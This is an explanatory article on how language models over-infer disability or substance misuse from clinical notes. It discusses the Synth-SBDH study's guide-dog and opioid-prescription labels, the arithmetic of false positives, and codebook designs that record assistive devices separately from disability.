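# How language models mislabel patients as disabled or as misusing drugs when they read clinical notes

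## From a clinical note to a label in a patient's record

A clinical note is free text about a patient, written by a clinician or drafted by software for a clinician to sign. Hospitals keep notes in the electronic health record alongside structured fields such as diagnosis codes, laboratory results and medication orders. A computer can search and count the fields directly, but the notes have to be read first, and hospitals and researchers increasingly use large language models to read them. The model returns labels from a fixed list, such as "housing: unstable" or "substance abuse: yes, current", a task usually called extraction. One error is to add information that no clinician wrote. For example, the model may label a patient disabled because the note mentions a guide dog, or a drug misuser because of an opioid prescription.

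### What notes hold that coded fields lack

The informatics researcher S. Trent Rosenbloom described a trade-off between structured entry and free text at an April 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *The Health Record in Depth* (2024). Structured entry makes information easy to reuse and compile, but it gets in the way of a full narrative. Free text keeps the patient's story but is hard to reuse.

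Clinicians record much of what they know about a patient's life in the narrative text of their notes, including who does the shopping, whether the patient drinks and whether the rent is paid. Researchers call the circumstances and habits that affect health, such as housing, work and substance use, social and behavioral determinants of health (SBDH). The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnosis codes, covers many of them and includes "Z codes" for social circumstances, but clinicians seldom enter Z codes. In a 2022 survey that Julia Adler-Milstein presented at the workshop, 81% of physicians recorded social circumstances in free text and 46% used diagnosis codes.

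The gap is much wider when researchers count patients. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, human annotators found at least one social category in the notes of 1,621 of 1,646 hospital patients, while the codes held such information for 46. The gap also appears in diagnoses with a behavioral side. V. G. Vinod Vydiswaran told the same workshop that ICD codes identified 29% of patients with risky drinking, while software that searched the text for clues such as the number of drinks or a drunk-driving citation identified 87%.

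Researchers want to use this material as variables in studies of large populations. Hospitals want to find patients who need help, such as a ride to the clinic or a visit from an addiction specialist, without paying staff to read every chart. Neither should assume the notes are complete, because patients whom Adler-Milstein and her colleagues asked directly reported far more social needs than the record contained.

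### One invented note, from text to database

Take an invented note from a surgical follow-up clinic:

> 71-year-old man, three weeks after right hip replacement. Wound clean. Gets about with a walker. Oxycodone 5 mg at night as prescribed, tapering. Lives alone; daughter does the shopping. Brother died of a heroin overdose in 2019.

Before a model reads a clinical note, someone has to write a codebook, the definitions and rules that tell annotators or a model when a label applies. For substance misuse, the label might be "yes" if the clinician records that the patient now takes an illicit drug or takes a medicine other than as prescribed, and "none" otherwise. The codebook also has to specify whose substance use counts, and when. For *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a codebook with seven domains and 23 subcategories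 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. They counted only circumstances that were current, the patient's own and not hypothetical. Their two annotators had three training sessions and still had to discuss whether an application for public housing was "hypothetical".

The codebook then goes into a prompt. The prompt at Mass General Brigham had three parts: a role for the model to adopt, the definitions, and step-by-step instructions that ended in a fixed output format, with "none" as a permitted answer. Keyword rules first found a likely mention in the note, and the model received only that mention and the 150 characters on either side. An excerpt that short can leave out the sentence that explains why a patient has a walker.

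For the invented note, a model might return this:

| Label | Value | Evidence span |
|---|---|---|
| Living situation | lives alone | "Lives alone" |
| Disability | yes, current | "Gets about with a walker" |
| Substance misuse | yes, current | "Oxycodone 5 mg at night" |

The evidence span is the exact wording a label is based on. The first row is correct, and the model rightly left out the brother's heroin use. In the second row, the model wrongly labeled the use of a walker three weeks after hip surgery as a disability, though the surgeon never recorded one. The label in the third row breaks the codebook's rules because the words "as prescribed" come right after the quoted text.

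Finally, software stores the result. A database row may hold only a patient number, a label, a value and a date, so a later reader sees "substance misuse: yes" but no mention of oxycodone. Many projects also merge notes into one answer per patient. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, tested a pipeline on patients of University of Florida Health and marked a domain as present if a matching concept appeared in any of a patient's notes over a year. Under that rule, a single misreading is enough to mark the domain as present, even if forty other notes contain no match.

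### Stated and inferred

A label is stated if the note contains it, and inferred if the reader has to add an assumption. Substance misuse is stated in "injects heroin daily." Disability is inferred from "gets about with a walker," because the reader has to assume that the patient will keep needing the walker. Misuse is also inferred from "asked for an early oxycodone refill," because the reader has to assume that the patient took more than the prescribed dose, rather than losing the bottle or planning a trip.

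The ability to infer what a note implies is a large part of the reason for using a language model instead of a keyword search. At Mass General Brigham, the models took "patient needs WIC" as a sign of food insecurity because WIC is a US food program for women, infants and children. The team's rule-based system missed it. Because inference can be useful, Wang, Kabir and colleagues wrote the prompt in three styles. The strict style required explicit evidence, the balanced style also accepted what the text strongly implied, and the liberal style accepted whatever was reasonably likely from context. When they reviewed one model's errors under the strict style, they found that it had missed some implied circumstances and, in other passages, had assigned labels on evidence that didn't meet the codebook's criteria.

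So a project has to decide which assumptions to allow, and it can decide differently for each label. A wrong "lives alone" may lead to a needless phone call. Disability and substance misuse are sensitive categories because the label can expose a person to stigma, discrimination or special legal treatment. A doctor who sees "substance abuse" in a chart may doubt the patient's account of pain, and a disability label can affect benefits or work. At the National Academies workshop, Adler-Milstein warned against relying on social data from records to decide who is eligible for services. Kensaku Kawamoto, who moderated the session, said that for a Social Security disability claim such information should come from the patient. The two categories are also hard to define, which leaves more to the model's interpretation.

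### Where labels end up, and which uses are live

A wrong label poses the least risk to patients in a research dataset, where no one bases treatment on it. Abhyankay, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language models to extract cancer staging data from clinical documentation* that a model at Truveta, a US health-data company, extracted 2.7 million cancer-staging records from more than 2.1 million notes. A patient registry is a maintained list of people with one condition. Staff still abstract most registry data by hand, though research groups have validated language-model pipelines for the task.

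Clinicians see a risk alert while they are caring for the patient. From March to October 2023, the University of Wisconsin's hospital screened notes for opioid misuse as clinicians entered them, using an older kind of neural network rather than a large language model. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, count 4,328 alerts across 157 hospitalizations, and clinicians dismissed roughly nine in ten without documenting a reason. The alert appeared when the predicted probability passed 0.05. It read "This patient is at High Risk for Opioid Misuse", according to the UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*. A clinician who took "high risk" to mean "probably" would have misread a score of 6%. The published results stop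 in October 2023, so they don't show whether the screener is still in use. The US health-technology office, ASTP (2025), found predictive AI in 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in 2024, but that figure covers predictive models of every kind, not just tools that read notes.

The problem list is the record's running list of a patient's diagnoses, and other clinicians will see the labels on it. University College London Hospitals use MiADE, which is also not a large language model. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* describes it as in live clinical use. When a clinician saves a note, MiADE can show suggested diagnosis codes beside the text. According to *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, the clinician adds them with a few clicks or ignores them.

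The most widespread use of language models here is drafting notes. An "ambient scribe" records the conversation between patient and clinician, and a language model turns it into a draft that the clinician reviews, edits and signs. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest record system, belonged to health systems that had adopted such a tool or were installing one. Epic released its own in February 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, more than 200 organizations also use Epic's AI to automate billing codes, which can carry a label too. Scribes were less common in British general practice. In August 2025, 14% of the 1,003 doctors who answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* used one. About a third of those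 users met errors often or always, though most of the errors were minor. If the clinician doesn't remove a model's assumption from a draft, it stays in the patient's note and becomes source text for the next extraction.

The real use most similar to the invented example is at Duke University's hospitals. Since November 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has written a summary of each patient's social needs into the record at discharge, using notes and nurses' screening data. Staff read the summary before they make follow-up calls. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Report* (2026) gives 13,491 hospitalizations so far and an accuracy score of 4.85 out of 5, based on ten summaries rated by physicians and social workers. That is a very small sample. If a quarter of all summaries contained a false label, about one in eighteen samples of ten would contain none.

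The Boston and Florida pipelines come from studies, and the Florida team states that its tool played no part in care. This is typical of the field. Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 142 studies that used software to find social determinants in text, and named limited evaluation of real-world deployment as one of the main gaps. None of the published accounts of live systems above describes a language model adding "disability" or "substance misuse" to a problem list without a clinician.

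### How to count the errors

Researchers score a model by comparing its labels with a reference standard, usually the judgment of experts who read the same notes. In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to label 1,000 patients for substance misuse, and 20 of them misuse a substance according to the reference standard.

| | Misuse | No misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives the label | 18 | 49 | 67 |
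| Model does not | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 49 are false positives, labels that the reference standard does not support. Five measures come out of the table:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the model labels: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model leaves unlabelled: 931 of 980, or 95%.
- The false positive rate is the remainder, 49 of 980, or 5%.
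- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of labels given that are correct: 18 of 67, or 27%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × 18 / (2 × 18 + 49 + 2), or 0.41.

If 20 of 1,000 patients misuse a substance, nearly three in four of the labels from a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will be false. Patients who don't misuse a substance outnumber those who do by 49 to one, so even a 5% error rate among them produces 49 false labels, compared with 18 correct ones. If 200 of the 1,000 patients misused a substance, the same model would give 180 correct labels and 40 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 82%. To reach 90% with only 20 true cases and the same sensitivity, the model could produce no more than two false positives, which requires a specificity of 99.8%.

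Merging a patient's notes into one label makes a false label more likely. If a model wrongly flags one note in 200, the errors are independent, and a single flagged note is enough to label the patient, then a patient with 20 notes has almost a 10% chance of a false label. Real errors are not independent, because clinicians copy misleading phrases from old notes into new ones.

Published scores seldom reflect any of this. Rajwal and colleagues found median F1 scores of roughly 0.75 to 0.85. One of the best models at Mass General Brigham reached an F1 of 0.88 on subcategories, with 283 correct labels, 37 false and 39 missed. But the test used passages that keyword rules had selected as likely to have social content, about ten per subcategory, so true cases were far more common than in an ordinary ward's notes. Wang, Kabir and colleagues also tested 500 unfiltered passages and saw few false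 positives, though only 42 of those passages contained anything to label.

The Florida pipeline performed much worse against patients' own reports than in earlier tests. It uses a smaller language model trained for the task, and its F1 had been above 0.90 on passages marked up by experts. Wang, Guo and colleagues then compared its labels with a confidential survey of 414 patients. The pipeline flagged 44 patients for drug use, but none of them were among the 15 who reported it. Its positive predictive value was therefore zero, although its specificity was 89% and its overall accuracy was 86%. A program that flagged nobody would have had an accuracy of 96%. The survey is an imperfect reference, since people may not admit to drug use even in confidence, and on other topics the patients' answers agreed only modestly with those they had given in the hospital's own questionnaire. Some of the 44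 may well have used drugs, so the true share of correct labels could be higher than zero.

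## The guide dog and the prescribed opioids in the Synth-SBDH study

In *Synth-SBDH*, Mitra, Druhl and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write thousands of short passages about invented patients in the style of clinical notes and label each passage for social and behavioral determinants of health. Two experts checked a fifth of the passages. They found that GPT-4 had labeled a veteran's opioid prescription as substance abuse, and they remarked on a label that treated a guide dog as a sign of disability.

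The study also used an old model, GPT-4-0613, which OpenAI released in June 2023, so its error rates can't be carried over to current models. The individual cases are still useful because the team published the text, the label, the model's rationale and the codebook, so a reader can trace how each label came about.

### How GPT-4 wrote and labeled the snippets

The team, from the University of Massachusetts and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), wanted training data for small language models that a remote clinic could run on modest computers. Real notes are private, and expert labels are expensive. An earlier set of labeled VA notes cost about $413,000 and took more than two and a half years. GPT-4 produced the synthetic set within days for about $90.

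The fullest account of the procedure is the conference version, which Mitra, Yang and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. The team first defined 15 categories, including "patient disability" and "substance abuse". The two experts wrote three seed examples for each category, 45 in all, in the language of VA notes. Every prompt to GPT-4 contained the definitions and ten seed examples drawn at random, and asked for 20 new snippets of no more than three sentences. For each label, GPT-4 had to give five things:

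- the evidence span
- a short rationale
- the category
- whether the circumstance was present ("yes" or "no")
- whether it was current or in the past

Repeated prompts produced 14,244 snippets. The team removed 690 that broke the required format and 4,787 that were too similar to others, which left 8,767 snippets with 14,342 labels. The snippets average under 14 words.

This task differs from extraction because GPT-4 wrote both the text and the labels. The prompt also asked for at least one of the 15 categories in every snippet, so the set lacks text that mentions none of them, which makes up most of a real chart. The study therefore can't show how often GPT-4 would attach a false label in a hospital, but it does show some of the assumptions GPT-4 made when it had a codebook and few other constraints.

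### The guide dog

GPT-4 attached two disability labels, both marked present and current, to the sentence "The patient is blind and relies on a guide dog for mobility." One label has the word "blind" as its evidence span and the rationale that blindness is a disability. The other has the phrase about the dog as its evidence span and the rationale that reliance on a guide dog is a sign of disability.

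Only the second label is an inference, and it doesn't change the patient's record. The same sentence contains the word "blind", and one of the experts' seed examples treats blindness as a disability, so the patient would get "disability: yes" with or without the dog. The inference would matter if a note mentioned only the dog, for instance because the patient trains guide dogs for other people. Mitra and colleagues give no such example.

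The codebook also encouraged the inference. It defined patient disability as an impairment with an effect on daily life, and it accepted "the presence of assistive devices" as evidence of one. A military disability rating or benefit payments for a disability also counted. A guide dog is not a device in the ordinary sense, so GPT-4 stretched the definition, though only slightly.

One of the seed examples, "Veteran no longer requires a walker for ambulating", goes further than the definition. The experts labeled it as disability, not present, reasoning that a patient who doesn't need assistive devices no longer has a disability. By that reasoning, the veteran was disabled for as long as they needed the walker, whatever the reason. The man with the walker in the invented surgical note would count as disabled too, and an expert who applied this codebook would probably mark that label correct.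 Whether a device alone should be enough is a question about the definition, and a model that follows the definition it was given isn't making an error.

The authors called the guide dog label "an interesting assumption" and listed it next to two extrapolations they approved of. In one, GPT-4 put suicidal behavior under psychiatric symptoms without being told to. In the other, it took a social worker's help with a prescription plan as a sign that the patient faced no barrier to care. In the same list, the authors described actual errors in plainer terms, such as "illogical conclusion", so the experts most likely accepted the guide dog label.

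### The car accident

A better example of an invented disability comes from the snippet "Patient has been involved in a car accident recently and is experiencing injuries." GPT-4 labeled the evidence span "involved in a car accident" as patient disability. Its rationale was that the accident might have caused physical trauma or injuries.

The rationale was worded tentatively about injuries that the sentence states outright. But an injury does not necessarily cause a disability, and the snippet doesn't mention an impairment of daily life, an assistive device, a payment or a rating, so even this broad codebook doesn't support the label. The experts discarded the label as a "far-fetched inference" and used the case in their review guidelines as an example of what to discard.

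### The prescribed opioids

In the opioid snippet, a veteran has continuing back pain and "has been prescribed opioids for pain management". GPT-4 correctly labeled "back pain" as pain, but it labeled "prescribed opioids" as substance abuse, marked as present and current. Nothing in the sentence suggests that the veteran took more than the prescribed dose, took the drug for another purpose or had an opioid use disorder.

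The rationale for the second label was "The patient has been provided with prescription medication for pain management." This accurately paraphrases the snippet and gives no reason to suspect abuse. A reviewer who read only the rationale would find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in the step from the rationale to the label. The experts rated GPT-4's rationales 3.66 out of 4 on average, but a rationale can describe the text correctly and still fail to support the label.

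Mitra and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 had "some difficulty" telling substance abuse from legitimate use of prescribed controlled drugs. They gave only this example and no count, so the error could have been common or rare.

The codebook's definition of substance abuse may have contributed. It "covers the use of both legal (alcohol, tobacco) and illicit substances", along with addiction, treatment, sobriety groups and relapse. Read literally, this includes taking a prescribed opioid, which is a legal substance. A person would probably assume that alcohol and tobacco were the only legal substances meant, but the definition doesn't mention prescribed medicines.

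The experts had written down the rule that GPT-4 needed. In a seed example about a patient with opioid use disorder who used fentanyl, their rationale was that illicit or prescription drugs count as substance abuse when a person uses them "outside their intended use". Every prompt included the broad definition, but this rule appeared only in the rationale of one of the 45 examples. Each prompt contained ten examples drawn at random, so about 22% of prompts would have included the rule.

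It is unclear from the published material how much of the error came from the codebook. GPT-4 might have made the same mistake with a narrower definition, but the team did not rerun the prompt to check. Other seed examples also taught GPT-4 to treat receiving help as evidence of a problem. One labeled a patient who received a food box as food insecure, and another treated any mention of relationship counseling as the loss of a relationship. These examples could have led GPT-4 to treat a prescription for a controlled drug as a sign of abuse.

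Even where GPT-4 applied this definition correctly, the label is not necessarily evidence of misuse in the usual sense. A patient who smokes cigarettes or drinks alcohol gets the label "substance abuse: yes, current", though the definition excludes marijuana. Someone who sees that label in a database without the codebook could easily take it to mean illicit drugs.

As with the opioid snippet, GPT-4 had no evidence of substance abuse in "Patient was in prison for five years due to drug trafficking", but it labeled the trafficking as substance abuse. The experts changed the category to legal problems, since a person can sell drugs without taking them.

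### What the experts changed

The two experts reviewed all 1,755 snippets in the test set, a random fifth of the data. Both had degrees in biology and at least eight years of experience annotating health records, and one also had a master's in public health. They had also written the seed examples and co-written the paper, so their review was not independent of the codebook.

For each of GPT-4's 2,906 labels in the test set, they could keep it, correct it or discard it. They also added labels that GPT-4 had missed. These are the results for the two sensitive categories and for all categories together:

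| Category | GPT-4 labels reviewed | Kept | Corrected | Discarded | Added by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient disability | 171 | 134 | 11 | 26 | 16 |
| Substance abuse | 255 | 210 | 38 | 7 | 22 |
| All categories | 2,906 | 2,478 | 286 | 142 | 581 |

The experts discarded 15% of the disability labels, compared with 5% of all labels. They discarded only 3% of the substance abuse labels but corrected 15%. After the review, 23 of the snippets had no label left.

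The review table may overstate the share of GPT-4's disability and substance abuse labels that the experts kept. Another table in the appendix counts the test set labels as GPT-4 originally gave them, with 187 for disability and 262 for substance abuse. The two tables' overall totals agree, apart from two labels for which GPT-4 made up its own categories. The most likely explanation is that the review table lists a corrected label under the category the experts moved it to. The drug trafficking label would then appear as a correction under legal problems, not substance abuse. If that is right, the experts kept 72% of the disability labels (134 of 187), not the 78% the review table implies, and 80% of the substance abuse labels, not 82%.

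The experts corrected a label if its evidence span, category, presence or period was wrong, and they discarded unnecessary labels as well as false ones, so none of these figures is a count of over-inference. Some corrections had nothing to do with how GPT-4 read the text. It had to choose between "current" and "history" for every label, while the experts could also write "unclear" when a snippet gave no indication of time.

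The counts can also leave out cases of over-inference, because the experts judged the labels by the codebook. If the codebook accepts a walker as evidence of disability, a label based only on a walker is counted as correct in the "kept" column. The number of unsupported disability labels could be well above 26 under a stricter definition.

The experts' labels matched each other 77.8% of the time, and they held several sessions to settle the differences. Two experienced annotators might therefore have disagreed about some of GPT-4's "errors".

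Disability was among the harder categories for GPT-4. In 2024, Mitra and colleagues listed it as one of the three most difficult, along with physical isolation and loss of relationship. The 2025 version lists violence instead of disability, although the counts are the same. GPT-4 did worse on violence than on disability if the labels it missed count as errors, because the experts had to add 44 violence labels. But considering only the labels it gave, it did worse on disability, and this is the relevant comparison for someone worried about false labels.

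### GPT-4 as its own reviewer

The team also asked GPT-4 to judge whether each label was correct. The prompt repeated the 15 definitions, gave some sample judgments and presented one label at a time with its snippet, but without the original rationale. GPT-4 approved 90.78% of the labels.

GPT-4 approved its own labels at a rate between five and six percentage points higher than the experts, who approved 2,478 of the 2,906 labels, or about 85%. The gap appears to be about 20 points when the self-review is compared with the paper's figure of 71.06% for agreement between GPT-4 and the experts. That figure is 2,478 out of 3,487, a total that includes 581 labels the experts added. GPT-4 was not asked to look for missing labels when it reviewed its own work.

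Even with that smaller gap, GPT-4 missed many errors. An approval rate of 90.78% means that it approved about 2,638 labels and rejected about 268. The experts had corrected or discarded 428. Even if all of GPT-4's rejections were right, it approved at least 160 of those 428 labels, or 37%. The real number is higher if GPT-4 also rejected some labels that the experts kept.

GPT-4 reviewed its own labels with the same codebook, so a label that followed from a loose definition could pass review for the same reason. The published result is a single percentage for all categories and doesn't identify which labels passed, so GPT-4 may have caught the opioid error or approved it. The result is specific to one early model checking itself, and a different judge model with better instructions could do better.

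### The labels nobody reviewed

The experts reviewed only the test set. The team released the 6,136 training snippets with GPT-4's labels unchanged, including 608 for patient disability and 842 for substance abuse. Because the team chose the test set at random, the training set probably contains errors at a similar rate. If so, experts reviewing it would have discarded about 85 to 90 of the disability labels and about 23 of the substance abuse labels, and corrected others.

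A model trained on those snippets could learn to repeat the errors. To reduce that risk, Mitra and colleagues trained in two stages, first on the synthetic snippets and then on real notes that people had labeled. They argue that the second stage helps offset errors from the first. They recommend that users who train on the synthetic data alone also collect a reasonable sample of human-labeled text.

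The study's tests on real notes were encouraging overall, but they could hardly have detected the opioid error. One test used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. Adding the synthetic data raised the F1 for substance abuse from 0.87 to 0.91 for RoBERTa, a small language model, and left it about the same for two others. But that test's reference labels combined alcohol, tobacco and drug use, and came from the social history section of each summary. Doctors usually list prescriptions elsewhere, so a model that had learned to treat every opioid prescription as abuse could have scored just as well.

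The synthetic data also helped larger models less. Llama 3 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, performed about equally well with and without the synthetic data on both sets of real notes. A hospital that already uses a large model would therefore gain little from the dataset and would take on its labeling errors. Anyone who trains on it can at least search the substance abuse labels for evidence spans that mention a prescription and check those by hand.

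The authors posted *Synth-SBDH* in June 2024 and revised it in October. The conference version, published in November 2025, has the same cases and review counts. It reports no correction of the training labels, though the authors say they will consider text from other hospitals and in other formats for the next version. There is no sign so far of a published erratum or of published work by another group that builds on the dataset, but the data and trained models are free to download and some use may go unreported.

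Newer datasets use real notes again. On September 1, Gu, He and Yang (2026) released *MIMIC-III-Ext-SBDH*, a separate set of labels for social and behavioral determinants built on MIMIC-III. Access requires credentials, the kind of restriction that led Mitra's team to invent notes.

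## What an assistive device shows about disability

Whether a walker is evidence of disability depends on the codebook's definition of disability. The word can refer to a medical impairment, a limit on what a person can do, a legal status or a decision about benefits. A patient can be disabled in one sense and not another, so whoever writes the codebook has to choose a definition.

### Four meanings of disability

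In the medical sense, disability is an impairment of the body or mind, such as paraplegia or deafness, and the usual evidence is a diagnosis. But a diagnosis is often a poor guide to what the patient can do. The AHIMA Foundation's *Equitable care for patients with disabilities starts with documentation in the EHR* points out, for example, that the code for a stroke doesn't show whether the patient now has trouble with walking, communication, sight or thinking.

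The World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF) defines disability more broadly, as the result of an interaction between a person and their surroundings. It includes limits on activities and on taking part in social life as well as impairments. *A roadmap to reduce information inequities in disability with digital health* (Newman-Griffis, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2022) describes two patients with the same condition who would score the same on an unaided walking test, although one has the support they need in the places where they spend their time and the other faces serious barriers there. The ICF counts assistive devices as part of a person's surroundings, so a wheelchair can reduce a disability as well as indicate one.

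To count activity limits, statisticians often use six questions from the Washington Group, a United Nations body. The questions cover seeing, hearing, walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, self-care and communicating. A person usually counts as disabled if they have "a lot of difficulty" with at least one of these or cannot do it at all. The hearing question is about difficulty "even if using a hearing aid(s)", according to *DSWG Disability Core Surveillance Data* (2026), a document from CSTE, the US association of state epidemiologists. In another US survey, people rate their hearing without a hearing aid, according to the CDC, the national public health agency. Someone who hears well with an aid could therefore count as having a hearing difficulty in one survey and not in the other.

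The legal and benefit meanings of disability depend on rules that clinicians don't apply. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whose impairment substantially limits a major life activity, and it generally judges that limit without counting the help they get from a device. Social Security pays disability benefits to adults who can't do substantial work because of a condition that is expected to last at least a year or end in death. The Department of Veterans Affairs rates conditions linked to military service by percentage, and a veteran with a 10% rating for ringing in the ears may have no trouble with daily activities.

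Three invented patients show how far the answers can differ:

| Patient | Medical impairment | Washington Group questions, answered today | Americans with Disabilities Act | Social Security disability benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant with paraplegia who uses a wheelchair and works full time | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Teacher with hearing loss who hears well with hearing aids | yes | no | probably | no |
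| Man with a walker three weeks after hip replacement | yes, for now | probably | probably not | no |

The man with the walker probably counts under the Washington Group questions because they set no minimum duration. A project that counts only lasting disability has to add a time limit. *Mobility Disability (v1) Definition Fact Sheet & Technical Brief* (Nilz, Austhof and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition for counting emergency visits by people with mobility disabilities. The definition leaves out conditions that generally last less than six months.

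For clinical notes, a limit on activity is usually the most practical choice, because clinicians write down what patients can and can't do. *Linking Free Text Documentation of Functioning and Disability to the ICF* describes rich information on mobility, self-care and domestic life in the health records that Social Security collects for benefit claims. A model can't determine from such information whether a court or an agency would call the patient disabled, so it should return a legal status or benefit rating only if the note contains one. Naming the label after what it measures also helps, because "difficulty walking, current" is much harder to misread than "disabled".

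### Recording the device separately from the disability

A codebook can avoid many false labels if it treats the device as a fact of its own, with five fields:

- Device: what it is, and whether the note shows that someone uses it.
- User: the patient, another person or unclear.
- Purpose: the reason the note gives, or "not stated".
- Duration: temporary, lasting or "not stated".
- Disability: what the patient has difficulty doing, with its own evidence span, and whether the difficulty is stated or inferred.

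If a device is the only evidence of disability, the disability field stays at "not stated". The rule needs exceptions for guide dogs, white canes and patients' own power wheelchairs, since hardly anyone relies on one of these without a lasting difficulty.

A project can use a short list of assistive devices to fill in the disability field, as long as it marks each of these labels "inferred" so that a stricter project can remove them.

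Here is the rule applied to seven invented notes:

| Text in the note | In use | User | Purpose | Duration | Patient's disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Relies on her guide dog to get around" | yes | patient | getting around | not stated | difficulty seeing, inferred |
| "Raising a guide dog puppy for a charity" | not yet | future handler | training | not stated | not stated |
| "Tripped over husband's guide dog" | yes | husband | not stated | not stated | not stated |
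| "Can't put weight on left foot, crutches for six weeks after surgery" | yes | patient | recovery | temporary | difficulty walking, stated |
| "Porter took patient to X-ray in wheelchair" | yes | patient | hospital transport | one trip | not stated |
| "Walker ordered in May, never used it" | no | patient | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| "Wears hearing aids in both ears" | yes | patient | hearing | not stated | not stated |

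The user field matters most for the dogs. A puppy raiser is a volunteer who looks after a future guide dog while it is young, and doing this is not evidence that the volunteer has poor sight. The husband's dog is evidence about his sight, not the patient's. If a note says only "guide dog at home", any of the three situations is possible, and the model should mark the user as unclear.

The difficulty of the patient on crutches is real and recorded in the note, but it's unclear how long a difficulty must last to count as a disability. Storing the duration lets each user of the data decide. A discharge planner needs to know about the crutches this week, while a researcher who studies lasting disability can filter them out. Dating the label also lets software retire it after the six weeks are over.

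Hospitals often move patients by wheelchair even if they can walk. AAPM&R's *Wheelchair and power mobility*, a guide from the US academy of rehabilitation physicians, notes that wheelchairs in acute care are for short-term use, rentals suit temporary impairments, and people with lasting difficulty benefit from a chair fitted to them. A word such as "own" or "custom" is therefore better evidence of disability than "wheelchair" alone. Nilz and colleagues apply this distinction in their keyword search, which accepts "motorized wheelchair", "own wheelchair" and even the typo "owl wheelchair", but not "wheelchair" by itself.

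Other codebooks have looser rules about transport. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Mobility Functional Status Ascertainment in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models*, told annotators at the Mayo Clinic to mark impaired mobility for notes with "Arrival mode: Wheelchair", and for patients who arrived by ambulance or whose son provided the transportation. By that rule, someone who came by ambulance with a broken wrist would be marked as having impaired mobility. This may be acceptable for describing a single visit, but it would be misleading in a record of disability.

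The same codebook sensibly counts equipment in the home only if the note clearly indicates that the patient uses it. A patient may leave a walker in the closet because they have recovered, because it doesn't fit through the bathroom door, or because they dislike being seen with it. The May order shows that someone expected the patient to have difficulty, and the lack of use doesn't prove that they had none.

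Hearing aids are good evidence of hearing loss, so a project that defines disability as a medical impairment could reasonably infer disability from them. Under the Washington Group definition, the note would also have to describe how well the patient hears while wearing them.

### When a device is the only sign

A strict labeling rule will miss many disabled patients. According to the AHIMA Foundation, almost no hospitals or clinics record disability status consistently. A passing mention of a walker may be a clinic's only sign that a patient will need an examination table that can be lowered, and a mention of hearing aids may be the only reason anyone checks that the patient can follow the instructions before surgery.

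This is a good reason to act when a note mentions a device, but doing so doesn't require a disability label. Software can show "uses hearing aids" and prompt staff to ask what the patient needs. If the guess is wrong, staff have asked one unnecessary question. Asking also produces better information, since speakers at the National Academies workshop regarded self-reports as the gold standard.

Agaronnik, Lindvall and colleagues (2020) show in *Challenges of Developing a Natural Language Processing Method with Electronic Health Records* that the right threshold depends on the use. They ran keyword software over 303,182 notes of 14,877 patients with colorectal cancer, looking for people with chronic mobility disability. The software found wheelchair terms in 1,482 notes from 420 patients. The team read those notes and found that only 286 (19.3%), from 105 patients, included both the reason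 for the wheelchair and how long the patient had used it.

A clinic that wants to arrange accessible appointments could reasonably ask all 420 patients about their needs. A researcher who needs patients with a documented, lasting disability would start with the 105 and accept that the count is probably too low. The other 315 aren't necessarily false positives, because some may have used a wheelchair for years without a clinician writing down why.

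### Errors on real notes

No published study seems to have measured how often a language model labels a patient disabled because of a device alone. Agaronnik and colleagues come closest, but they used keywords and examined whether the notes were complete enough to determine disability. Recent work with language models addresses related tasks. For example, *Large Language Model–Supported Identification of Intellectual Disabilities in Clinical Free-Text Summaries* (Edwards, Pardiñas and colleagues, 2025) is about finding intellectual disability in clinical summaries. To measure how often models make the device error, a team would have to collect notes that mention a device, have experts record who used it, why and for how long, and count the disability labels based only on the device.

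In pilot tests, the emergency-visit definition, a simple search, had a positive predictive value of 74% in Tennessee and 32% in Colorado. The false positives included minor injuries, muscle aches from respiratory infections, and chronic pain with no sign of a mobility disability. The keyword "driving", meant to find people who have difficulty driving, also picked up patients who had difficulty with something else while driving to the hospital.

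After Nilz and colleagues removed some codes and added exclusions, the positive predictive value in a national test was 91.7%. Some of the improvement may come from using national data, since the earlier figures were from single states. "Fever" is one of the exclusions, so the search as described would miss a wheelchair user who came in with a fever. The researchers intend the definition for tracking trends, not for finding individual patients.

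Software that uses context can do much better than keyword searches. Laurentiev and colleagues (2024) searched clinical notes for difficulty with daily activities, which may indicate how severe a patient's dementia is. For basic activities, such as washing and dressing, machine learning cut the false positive rate from 4.5% to 0.2%.

#### Impairments inferred from pain and dizziness

In the Mayo study, Liu, Garg and colleagues tested Llama 3, a large language model, on a similar inference, from a symptom to a limit on movement. They used 600 notes from three institutions in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Two institutions supplied notes from physical and occupational therapists, and the third supplied general clinic notes. The model read one section of a note at a time and labeled five kinds of mobility, such as walking or handling objects, as impaired, unimpaired or not mentioned.

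The model labeled a patient with "right hand pain, hand swelling" as impaired in handling objects. It treated knee pain during exercise as an impairment in walking, and it often labeled general mobility as impaired when a section mentioned dizziness, headaches or weakness. The annotators had rejected such labels because the text described no limit on movement. The authors still considered many of the inferences clinically reasonable.

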